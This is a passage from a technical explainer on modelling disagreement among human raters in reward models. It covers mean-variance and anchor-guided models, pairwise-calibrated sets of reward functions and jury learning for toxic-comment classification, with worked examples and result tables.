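| Raters agreed on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters were split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |

The models' predictions were less decisive for ties, so the models had learned something about close calls. On MultiPref, though, their predictions were about as decisive when raters split as when raters agreed. Training on all votes made the models less confident overall but barely helped them distinguish disagreement from agreement. Soft labels give the same average gradient as separate votes, so this is a serious limitation for them too.

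Language models used as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that split annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Training the spread on graded votes

The 2023 loss uses only the direction of each vote, while Zhang and colleagues also used its strength. They again drew the scores r_A and r_B from normal distributions, then mapped the difference r_A − r_B to one of five labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The same limits, with negative signs, apply to preferences for B.

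This helps because a model trained only on the direction of votes can't distinguish the table's two columns. In both, 60% of the distribution of r_A − r_B lies above zero.

| Label | Mean difference 0.25, standard deviation 1 | Mean difference 1.01, standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 11% | 45% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 10% |
| Tie | 37% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 19% | 9% |
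| B significantly better | 4% | 26% |

Most raters in the first column have no strong preference, while most in the second have strong, opposing preferences. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the raters' labels, which pushes the model to predict the spread accurately.

Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the two scores are independent. During training, the variance of the difference is

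σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that the researchers tuned. If both standard deviations are 1.5 and ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 2.1 to 1.5. The reasoning is that people who find two responses similar will give them similar scores. But ties are an imperfect sign of correlation. The strict and lenient raters in the earlier example never declare a tie, so ρ would be zero even though their scores for A and B rise and fall together.

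HelpSteer2 also trained a categorical model directly on the scores from 1 to 5, and measured how divisive a response was by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.25 if the model predicts an even split between 1 and 5, and zero if it predicts that everyone will choose 3. It is also zero for an even split between 2 and 4, so the measure detects only extreme divisions.

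The main test was whether a model could pick out the split pairs. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a random split pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For Bradley-Terry models, a pair counted as more divided if the gap between its scores was small. For the mean-variance models, it counted as more divided if the means were close and the standard deviations were large.

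| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, KL loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Categorical, KL loss | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The KL-trained mean-variance model predicted individual raters' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model, so learning the spread didn't reduce accuracy. The 2023 loss did much worse on this measure. A public reward model with 70 billion parameters had an AUROC of only 0.400 on MultiPref, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

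Detection improves only modestly. An AUROC of 0.615 means the model puts a split pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order 38.5% of the time. If the model's scores for both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs would catch only about 33% of split pairs, or about 38% with the categorical model. The test sets were small, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The difference between 0.582 and 0.573 on HelpSteer2 is therefore negligible.

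The test may understate how much the models learned, because four votes are a noisy measure of division. If the public splits 80 to 20 on a pair, all four raters will agree 41% of the time.

The categorical model was still useful for finding cases for people to check. Zhang and colleagues ran it on responses to the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' requests. They then read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In another eight, the request was unclear. An assistant asked for clarification in six of those eight cases and lost in five.

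### Why votes don't fix the size of the spread

In the mean-variance model, different means and standard deviations can predict the same split of votes between A and B, so votes between A and B can't show which values are right, however many there are. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 3, the model predicts that A gets Φ(1/√18), or 59%, of the votes. If A's mean is 1/3 higher and both standard deviations are 1, it predicts Φ((1/3)/√2), which is also 59%.

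Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, proved that this ambiguity extends to the whole model. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted votes, and neither does adding a constant to every mean. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Because raters compare only responses to the same request, the multiplier can differ between requests. A standard deviation of 3 for one request and 1 for another therefore doesn't show that people disagree more about the first.

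The categorical loss has a similar gap. It depends only on which level is higher, so moving the top level from 5 to 50 greatly changes the variance but none of the predicted votes. The variance therefore depends on the developer's choice to space the levels evenly.

Zhang and colleagues' graded votes provide some of the missing information. If the scores are independent and a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, as in their paper, the model with standard deviations of 3 predicts 9% ties and the one with standard deviations of 1 predicts 27%. Graded votes can help distinguish the two models only if "slightly better" means about the same to every rater.

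Fang and colleagues instead add information about single responses. They set two thresholds on the score scale, called anchors, which divide responses into something like bad, normal and good. If the thresholds are −1 and 1 and B has a mean of 0, the two descriptions that predicted the same vote predict different ratings of A.

| Prediction | A's mean 1, both standard deviations 3 | A's mean 1/3, both standard deviations 1 |
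|---|---|---|
| Votes for A over B | 59% | 59% |
| Ratings of A below −1 | 25% | 9% |
| Ratings of A between −1 and 1 | 25% | 66% |
| Ratings of A above 1 | 50% | 25% |

The calculation also works in reverse. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of ratings above the lower threshold τ₁ and the upper threshold τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points below which a standard normal curve has those shares. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

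If 75% of ratings are above −1 and 50% are above 1, z₁ is about 0.67 and z₂ is 0. The standard deviation is then 2/0.67, or about 3, and the mean is −1 + 3 × 0.67, or about 1. One threshold would not be enough, because the model could multiply the standard deviation and the mean's distance from that threshold by the same number without changing any prediction.

Anchors fix the size of the spread but not its shape. Suppose people either love or hate a response, so half of the ratings are below −1 and half are above 1. Then z₁ and z₂ are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. If 10% of ratings fall between −1 and 1 and the rest split evenly, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 8. This correctly indicates a deep division, but it describes a single very wide peak instead of two.

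### Results with anchors made by models

Fang and colleagues trained models on both soft labels and anchor labels, giving the anchor loss a weight of 0.1. In simulations that drew anchor labels from the true spread, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. Real responses had no suitable anchor labels, so the researchers generated them with an existing Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

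The table shows how often models based on Llama-3.1-8B picked the preferred response on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P.

| Model | RewardBench, trained on MultiPref | RewardBench, trained on HelpSteer2 | PPE-P, trained on MultiPref | PPE-P, trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 87.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Mean-variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 88.2% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
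| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 88.0% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 88.8% | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 87.6% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

Anchors helped most on RewardBench after training on MultiPref. In the table's other columns, the gains over the model without anchors were below two points. Three of the twelve anchored results were slightly worse than that model's. The anchored models also did well at training an assistant and at choosing the best of several responses, as judged by another reward model. Choosing by a low quantile of the predicted spread improved the selected responses further.

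It's unclear how much of this comes from a better estimate of the spread. The Skywork model that supplied anchors scored 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, more than any model trained with its labels, so the labels may have helped simply by passing on a stronger model's judgments of quality. None of the competing models received the anchor labels, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash results are harder to explain this way, because that judge scored 81.7% and the models trained with its anchors scored 83.1% and 87.6%.

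Model-made anchors also differ from those in the proof, which give the share of people who would rate a response above each threshold. The experiments used a single verdict from one model for each response, which contains no information about disagreement among people. The fitted standard deviation may partly reflect how hard that model's verdicts are to predict. The experiments also excluded pairs that split raters exactly evenly, and the votes in one of the four datasets came from ten reward models instead of people. The benchmarks test whether a model picks the right response, not whether its standard deviations match how much people differ.

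### Learning directly from rating scales

If several people rate each response on a fixed scale, a reward model can learn the share of raters who choose each level. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early model of this kind. The model predicts the share of people who would put a response in each of six categories, which combine three degrees of helpfulness with a judgment of harmful or harmless. Each category has a fixed reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless down to −3 for unhelpful and harmful.

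The training loss, optimal transport, is the smallest total penalty for moving people between categories until the prediction matches the real shares. The penalty for moving a person is the difference between the two categories' rewards. If 10% of people belong in a category with a reward of 0.5, predicting a category with a reward of −1 for them adds 0.15 to the loss, and predicting the worst category adds 0.35. Cross-entropy would treat the two mistakes alike. But "unhelpful and harmless" and "helpful and harmful" both have a reward of −1, so confusing them adds nothing to the loss, although they are opposite kinds of failure.

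Li and colleagues had no real crowd data, so they asked a commercial language model to estimate how opinions would divide and to play various personas, which gave them 24,000 simulated distributions. When human judges chose among responses from five versions of an assistant, they picked the one trained with this loss 29.7% of the time and the one trained with a Bradley-Terry model 17.0% of the time. This suggests that the simulated ratings helped improve responses in general, but not that they matched real divisions among people.

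Before training the assistant, Li and colleagues also averaged the six rewards into one number. If 75% of people find a response helpful and harmless and 25% find it unhelpful and harmless, its reward is 0.5. A response that everyone finds harmless and moderately helpful gets the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one.

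## Can a few reward functions represent a divided population?

The models in the previous section give each response a spread of scores. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira (2025) instead use a small weighted set of reward functions, each giving every response a single score. Fang and colleagues class this as a distributional reward model, alongside the mean-variance and categorical ones.

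Suppose one reward function scores concise answers higher and has a weight of 0.6, and another scores detailed answers higher and has a weight of 0.4. Together they reproduce a 60 to 40 vote, although each function clearly favors one style. This difference between the functions is intentional, unlike in an ordinary ensemble, where members differ because they lack data.

The researchers fit the set of reward functions to vote shares alone, without rater identities or predefined groups. They argue that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, that people's preferences change with context, and that small groups may provide too little data to train a model.

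### Pairwise calibration

For a request x and two responses y₁ and y₂, the set predicts that the share of people who prefer y₁ is

p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σⱼ αⱼ × 1[rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂)]

Here rⱼ is a reward function and αⱼ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the bracket counts as 1 if the function scores y₁ higher and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true share, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when

E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε

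E is an average over requests and pairs of responses drawn from the starting model, so responses that the model rarely produces have little effect on the average.

An ε of 0.01 means a typical gap of 10 percentage points between predicted and true shares, which is large enough to miss a small minority. If 90% of people prefer one response in every pair, a single function that always predicts the majority's choice has an error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, even though it leaves out the other 10%.

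### A cycle of preferences

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Halpern and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that such a cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. The table compares four ways to represent the cycle.

| Model | A over B | B over C | C over A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, ABC | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.222 |
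| Best Bradley-Terry fit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.028 |
| ABC with weight 5/9, CBA with weight 4/9 | 56% | 56% | 44% | 0.025 |
| ABC, BCA and CAB, with weight 1/3 each | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0 |

Bradley-Terry gives all three responses the same score because each gets two-thirds of the votes against one rival and one-third against the other, which makes their Borda counts equal.

In this example, the votes also determine the mix of rankings in the population. The three majority shares add up to 2, so people agree with two of the majorities on average. No ranking can agree with all three, so everybody must agree with exactly two. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do, and only an equal mix of them gives two-thirds on every pair. If each majority were 70%, the shares would add up to 2.1, which no population of people with consistent rankings could produce.

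### How many reward functions are enough?

If the voters are consistent, a perfectly calibrated set for m responses to one request needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, or 46 for ten responses. But the researchers proved that finding such a set is NP-hard, even for a developer who knows every vote share exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in the number of responses.

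The proof uses the fact that some vote shares are impossible, as in the 70% example. A fast method for finding calibrated sets would also quickly check whether any population could produce a given table of shares. Repeating that check would solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is known to be hard. The problem is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences in a given list.

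An approximate set can be much smaller. For any error ε, there is a set with

k = ⌈1/(4ε)⌉

members, which is 25 for an ε of 0.01 and seven for 0.04. To see why, draw k people at random and give each person's own reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers y₁, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all pairs is then also at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible sample does no worse than the average.

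The required number of reward functions doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of requests. But developers can't use the proof to build the set, because nobody observes a person's complete reward function.

### Removing extreme members

A calibrated set can include a member with views that most people would reject. The researchers measure this with a disagreement score Φ, the probability that a reward function and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses. If Φ_min is the lowest score any function can achieve, a function is an outlier when

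Φ > β × Φ_min + (β + 1)√ε

The developer chooses a β of at least 2. Outliers then hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and removing them all leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². For example, if ε is 0.0001, Φ_min is 0.05 and β is 11, an outlier disagrees with people more than 67% of the time. Removing the outliers increases the typical gap from 1 percentage point to at most 11.

This theorem is not very informative about deeply divided populations. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, every reward function disagrees with a random person between 40% and 60% of the time. The threshold for an outlier is at least 80%, so no function can be one.

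When most people agree, an outlier may be the only function that represents a minority. Suppose the same 10% of people dissent on every pair. A function that represents them has a disagreement score of 0.9, while the lowest possible score is 0.1. In a perfectly calibrated set with β = 5, the threshold is 0.5, so the minority's function is an outlier. Removing it adds only 0.01 to the error.

### Training one member at a time

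Since finding an exact set is intractable, the researchers use a heuristic that adds one reward model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the vote shares, using squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the set's prediction from the observed share. The remainder is e = p − p̂.
3. Train a new reward model to minimise (e − sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))², leaving the earlier models unchanged.
4. Reset all the weights to minimise the set's squared error on the training data.
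5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the set reaches its planned size or the error on separate validation data stops falling.

In step 3, equal scores give a sigmoid of 0.5, so a remainder of zero pushes the new model toward whichever response comes second in the data. If the order is random, these pushes cancel out, and the average target is 0.5 + e.

The procedure can also fail to find an exact solution. In the cycle, a single reward model would score all three responses equally. Suppose a little noise in training makes it rank them ABC instead. The remainders are then −1/3 for A over B, −1/3 for B over C and 2/3 for C over A, so the next model learns the ranking CBA. Resetting the weights to 5/9 and 4/9 leaves remainders of 1/9, 1/9 and 2/9. The scores that best fit these again rank the responses CBA, which adds nothing new. The procedure stalls at an error of 0.025, although three rankings would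 fit exactly. Real training covers many requests at once, so it may not stall like this, but the theorem about small sets doesn't guarantee that the procedure will find a good one.

The researchers also proved that a set's error on the training data approaches its error on new data as the number of comparisons grows, apart from a constant due to sampling error in the vote shares. The guarantee is weaker for larger sets, which is one reason to keep them small. It is also far too loose to be useful for existing datasets. For six linear reward functions that use 4,096 features, the bound on the difference between the two errors doesn't fall below 1, the largest possible error, until there are about 28 million comparisons.

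### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained sets of eight reward models, all starting from versions of Llama-3-8B that could already follow instructions.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who voted | Average votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
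| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

On prompts held out of training, sets of two to four reward functions already had a lower squared error on all four datasets than an ideal single reward function that always picks the response most raters preferred. The gains levelled off at around six functions.

But the baseline is weak, because it treats a reward function as a ranking that predicts 0% or 100%. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, while a single Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% and have no error. The experiments left out the baseline of a single model trained on soft labels and scored on its predicted probabilities, so they don't show that several reward functions predict vote shares better than one.

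Even a model that always predicts 50% can beat the baseline. If a share p of raters chose the majority response, the baseline's error is (1 − p)² and this model's error is (p − 0.5)². The difference is 0.75 − p, so this model has the lower error whenever the average majority is below 75%. By the averages in the table, its error would be lower than the baseline's by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and higher by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. The result on Reddit TL;DR is therefore the most impressive of the four. The MultiPref average is also suspiciously low, since four raters who each tossed a coin would produce a higher average, 69%.

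A single model can represent a cycle if it reads both responses together instead of scoring them separately. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a language model trained to state the probability that one response is preferred to another. The researchers either fine-tuned it on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each or used reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate probabilities on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. Such a model could predict 67% for all three pairs in the cycle. The training votes came from another AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the work doesn't test how well the trained model would predict the preferences of a divided public.

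### A policy for each viewpoint

The stronger argument for a set of reward functions is their effect on the next step, training the assistant. A Bradley-Terry model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split still produces a policy that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time at β = 0.1, where β is now the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With two reward functions, the developer can train one policy to be concise and another to be detailed. Picking one at random, in proportion to their weights, would give each answer about as often as people prefer it. In the cycle, the Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so training on them leaves the starting model unchanged, whereas training on the three rankings separately produces one policy that favours A, one that favours B and one that favours C.

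This works only if each policy closely follows its reward function's ranking. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the policy gives the higher-scoring one only 73% of the time. Pairwise calibration ignores the size of the score gap, so policies trained on a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions could still give responses in the wrong proportions. The paper acknowledges this and describes its definition as an approximation for small β.

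To test whether the members had learned different preferences, the researchers had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though less on Reddit TL;DR than on the other datasets. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, one member chose a single short sentence, while another chose a longer explanation of how interpretations vary. On a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members chose the same response. The researchers picked these prompts as illustrations. They also selected from existing responses instead of training separate policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well a mix of trained policies would serve a divided public.

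### What anonymous votes can't reveal

Different populations can produce identical vote shares. If half of people rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA, every pairwise vote splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them ACB and half rank them BCA.

| | Half ABC, half CBA | Half ACB, half BCA |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
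| Rank B first | 0% | 50% |
| Rank B last | 0% | 50% |

Everyone in one population ranks B second, while half of the other population ranks it first and half ranks it last. Both pairs of rankings are perfectly calibrated to the votes, so a developer can't determine which pair describes the public by collecting more votes of the same kind.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that no method can always make an assistant give each response as often as people rank it first using pairwise shares alone, because those shares don't determine how many people rank each response first. They do set limits. Everyone who ranks B first prefers it to every rival, so B's share of first places can't exceed its lowest share against any rival. In the example, that limit is 50%, and the true figure could be anything from 0% to 50%. The paper's method works out which combinations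 of first-place shares are possible, then builds a policy that gives every group's favourite at least a certain fraction of the group's share. That fraction depends on the population.

The same problem arises across requests, because vote shares don't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. Each reward function in a calibrated set ranks the responses to any one request consistently, but across requests it may have a combination of tastes that no real person has.

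Linking two votes from the same person can tell such populations apart. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the ABC and CBA population, but prefers C to B in the ACB and BCA population.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses also helps. The share who rank the responses ABC equals the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B as the best of the three. That gives 50% − 0% = 50% for the ABC and CBA population, and 50% − 50% = 0% for the other population.

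*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for populations whose scores follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise votes don't determine how people's scores for different responses are correlated. For instance, if all the average scores are equal, the votes on every pair split evenly whatever the correlations are. Best-of-three choices determine both the averages and the correlations, up to changes in the scale and zero point of the scores that don't affect anyone's choices. A developer could use the correlations to predict a person's later preferences from their earlier ones.

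### Matching anonymous viewpoints to a new user

A developer may not need to know who held each view if a new user can answer a few questions. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to simulated control tasks such as driving and moving a robot arm. The method represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's numbers from the preferred one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary and treats each direction and its opposite as possible tastes.

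A new user compares a few behaviours, and each direction w gets a weight proportional to

exp(average of log sigmoid(w · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))))

where φ is the list of numbers for a behaviour. Directions that better predict the user's choices get more weight, and the weighted sum becomes that user's reward function, which the researchers then use to train a policy. They report that the method predicted new users' preferences more accurately than an earlier one that needs rater identities during training.

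These weights describe one user and, unlike the weights in a pairwise-calibrated set, don't measure how common a taste is. The method also hasn't been tested on an assistant's written responses, where a direction might mix length with tone or accuracy.

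## How does jury learning decide whose judgments count?

A calibrated set of reward functions gives each viewpoint a weight that matches its share of the votes. Jury learning instead lets a developer choose the weights by specifying a jury, for example six women and six men. A model then predicts how raters of each kind would judge a new item, so the data must identify each rater.

Gordon and colleagues, who developed jury learning for toxic online comments, object that a soft label shows how many people disagree but not who or why. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of raters will call a comment about transgender people toxic. The moderator of a forum for LGBTQ+ people may want to give LGBTQ+ raters more weight on such a comment, but can't tell from the prediction whether those raters are in the 40% or the 60%.

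An ordinary classifier also depends on who judged its training data, although nobody may have chosen those people with the forum in mind. Gordon and colleagues call them the classifier's implicit jury, which was 74% White in their dataset. A developer could recruit new raters in different proportions, but that is expensive and requires knowing in advance which groups disagree. With jury learning, the developer can form many different juries from one dataset.

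### Predicting one rater's score

The data come from Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five raters scored each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). The researchers deliberately included many comments of kinds that had divided people in a pilot study, so the dataset overstates how often people disagree about ordinary comments.

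Most raters scored only 20 comments, which is too few to learn a person's views from scratch. The model therefore borrows information from similar raters, much as a film recommendation system does. A recommendation system can usually also use other people's ratings of the film, but a toxicity model has to judge comments that nobody has rated. Gordon and colleagues combined the two kinds of system:

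1. BERTweet, a language model that learned from English tweets, turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Each rater has an embedding of 32 numbers, which the model learns from that person's ratings.
3. Each group, such as conservatives or parents, also has an embedding, which all its members share.
4. A Deep and Cross Network takes all these numbers and outputs the score it expects this rater to give this comment.

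The cross part of the network multiplies inputs together. In *DCN V2* (2020), which describes the network's use in recommendation systems, each cross layer computes

x_(l+1) = x₀ ⊙ (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l

Here x₀ is the original list of numbers, x_l is the output of the previous layer, W_l and b_l are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Multiplication matters because raters differ in what they object to, as well as in how strict they are. Suppose Ann scores an insult to a religion 3 and a swear word 1, while Ben scores them 1 and 3. A model that only adds a number for the rater to a number for the comment can't fit these scores, because its predictions for Ann and Ben would differ by the same amount and in the same direction on both comments. If a is 1 for Ann and −1 for Ben, and c is 1 for the insult and −1 for the swear word, then 2 + a × c gives all four scores.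 A single cross layer can compute this product, since c × (a − 1) + c = a × c.

The deep part is an ordinary neural network with three layers, which can learn other combinations of the inputs. Gordon and colleagues trained the whole system to minimise the squared error of its predictions. They stopped updating BERTweet after two passes through the data and trained the rest for eight more, because language models like BERTweet soon start to memorise their training data.

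### From jurors to a verdict

To use the model, a moderator fills twelve seats with descriptions. A description can be broad, such as "conservative", or combine several traits, such as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The moderator can also name individual raters from the dataset. The system then reaches a verdict on a comment as follows:

1. Pick raters at random who fit the description of each seat.
2. Predict each juror's score.
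3. Average the twelve scores.
4. Repeat this for 100 juries with the same composition.
5. Take the median of the 100 averages, and call the comment toxic if it is at least 1, the score for "slightly toxic".

Suppose the model predicts that four jurors will score a comment 4 and eight will score it 0. The average is 16/12, or 1.33, so the verdict is "toxic", even though eight of the twelve jurors see nothing wrong with it. Gordon and colleagues average the scores when the task is to predict a number, as in their toxicity experiments. For yes-or-no tasks they use a majority vote, which would make this comment "not toxic".

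| Predicted scores | Average | Verdict by average | Verdict by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 4s and eight 0s | 1.33 | Toxic | Not toxic, 8 to 4 |
| Three 4s and nine 0s | 1.00 | Toxic | Not toxic, 9 to 3 |
| Eight 1s and four 0s | 0.67 | Not toxic | Toxic, 8 to 4 |
| Twelve scores of 1.33 | 1.33 | Toxic | Toxic, 12 to 0 |

Jury learning still averages over people who disagree, but someone has chosen those people. Averaging lets a quarter of the jury outweigh a majority with mild objections if that quarter feels strongly enough. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats the rule for combining judgments as a separate choice and describes a welfare function that combines the jurors' utilities into one number. It warns that majority rules risk a tyranny of the majority, while utilitarian rules, which add up utilities, risk giving fanatics too much influence.

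The last row of the table shows a reason to prefer the average to a majority vote with this model. A model that minimises squared error predicts each person's expected score. If it can't distinguish the four of twelve jurors who will score a comment 4 from the eight who will score it 0, it predicts 1.33 for all of them. The average is still correct, but a majority vote on the predictions would be unanimous for "toxic" when the real jurors would vote 8 to 4 against.

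Taking the median of 100 juries makes the result depend less on who happens to be drawn. Suppose all twelve jurors come from a large group in which a third of members would score the comment 4 and the rest 0. A jury needs at least three 4s to reach an average of 1, so about 82% of juries call the comment toxic. The median jury has four 4s and averages 1.33. The system also reports how the 100 juries divided, so the moderator can see that the verdict depends partly on who was drawn.

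With this many juries, the verdict is usually close to the average of the groups' mean scores, weighted by each group's share of seats. If one group averages 2.0 and another 0.5, a jury with six seats for each gives a score of about 1.25, which counts as toxic. An ordinary classifier trained on data in which the first group supplied 20% of the ratings would predict about 0.8, which doesn't. The seats change how much each group counts, but a person who differs from the rest of their group still has little effect on the result. The interface counters this by showing each juror's predicted score and where it falls within the juror's group.

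Jury learning only partly resembles a jury trial. Simulated jurors don't discuss the case, and one person can choose all of them, whereas the two sides in an American trial argue over who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group, on purpose or by accident. They recommend that organisations publish their jury compositions and let the people affected challenge them. They describe the method as a form of procedural justice, so it makes the choice of jurors visible but doesn't guarantee a fair outcome.

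### Changing the jury

A jury's composition can depend on the comment, which Gordon and colleagues call a conditional jury. Their sample code fixes six seats and fills the other six with women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or with Black jurors if it contains "#blm". In an invented example, the members of a news-sharing site reserve four of twelve seats for the group that an article is about.

Each such rule adds another decision. A tweet about sexual harassment that doesn't use the hashtag gets the default jury. A tweet with both hashtags gets a jury with six women but no seats reserved for Black jurors, because the sample code stops at the first match. The researchers suggest sorting comments by topic instead, but someone would still have to decide who should judge each topic.

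A moderator can also ask how different the jury would have to be to reverse a verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k has now, p*_k the number it would have in the new jury, and s_k the group's predicted score. To change "not toxic" to "toxic", the system looks for the whole numbers p*_k that minimise

Σ (p_k − p*_k)²

while the seats still add up to 12 and the new average, Σ p*_k s_k/12, is above 1. The result is a counterfactual jury.

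Suppose group A has two seats and a predicted score of 2.4, while groups B and C have five seats each and predicted scores of 0.5. The average is 0.82, so the comment isn't toxic. One more seat for A raises the average to 0.98, which still isn't enough to make the comment toxic, but two more raise it to 1.13, which is. If both seats come from B, the squared changes in seats add up to 2² + 2² = 8. If one comes from B and one from C, they add up to 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. The smallest change that reverses the decision therefore gives each group four seats.

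Gordon and colleagues call this a convex optimisation problem, although strictly it isn't one when seats have to be whole numbers. That hardly matters for small problems, because a computer can try every possible division. For example, there are only 18,564 ways to divide twelve seats among seven groups.

If changing one seat would reverse the verdict, the decision depends heavily on who is on the jury. The search can't show which of the two juries is the right one.

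### How accurate are the simulated jurors?

Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that the model had not seen in training. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a rater's predicted and actual scores on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Model | What it knows besides the text | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Nothing about the rater | 0.90 |
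| Jury model without individuals | The rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Full jury model | The rater's groups and identity | 0.61 |

Group information accounts for 0.09 of the improvement, and information about the individual accounts for another 0.20, so the model does more than assign people the typical opinion of their group.

Much of the larger gain may come from learning how strict each person is in general. Kumar and colleagues kept an existing toxicity classifier, Google's Perspective API, and changed only the score at which it would flag a comment. Setting this threshold separately for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% when they set it for each demographic group. Gordon and colleagues didn't report results for a model that learns only each rater's strictness, so it's unclear how much their model captures about what particular people object to.

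The errors also became more even across groups.

| Raters | Number in the test | Error of the ordinary classifier | Error of the jury model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 6,077 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 6,985 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters, while the jury model's was about 5% higher. Smaller groups didn't necessarily have higher error, since the jury model's error was lowest for Hispanic raters, the smallest of these groups.

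A model can be about equally accurate for each group on average and still predict some people badly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual raters on 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more often with other raters. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with an increase in squared error equal to 2.5% of the scale's squared range, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The share of a dataset's texts that a person had rated had no significant effect.

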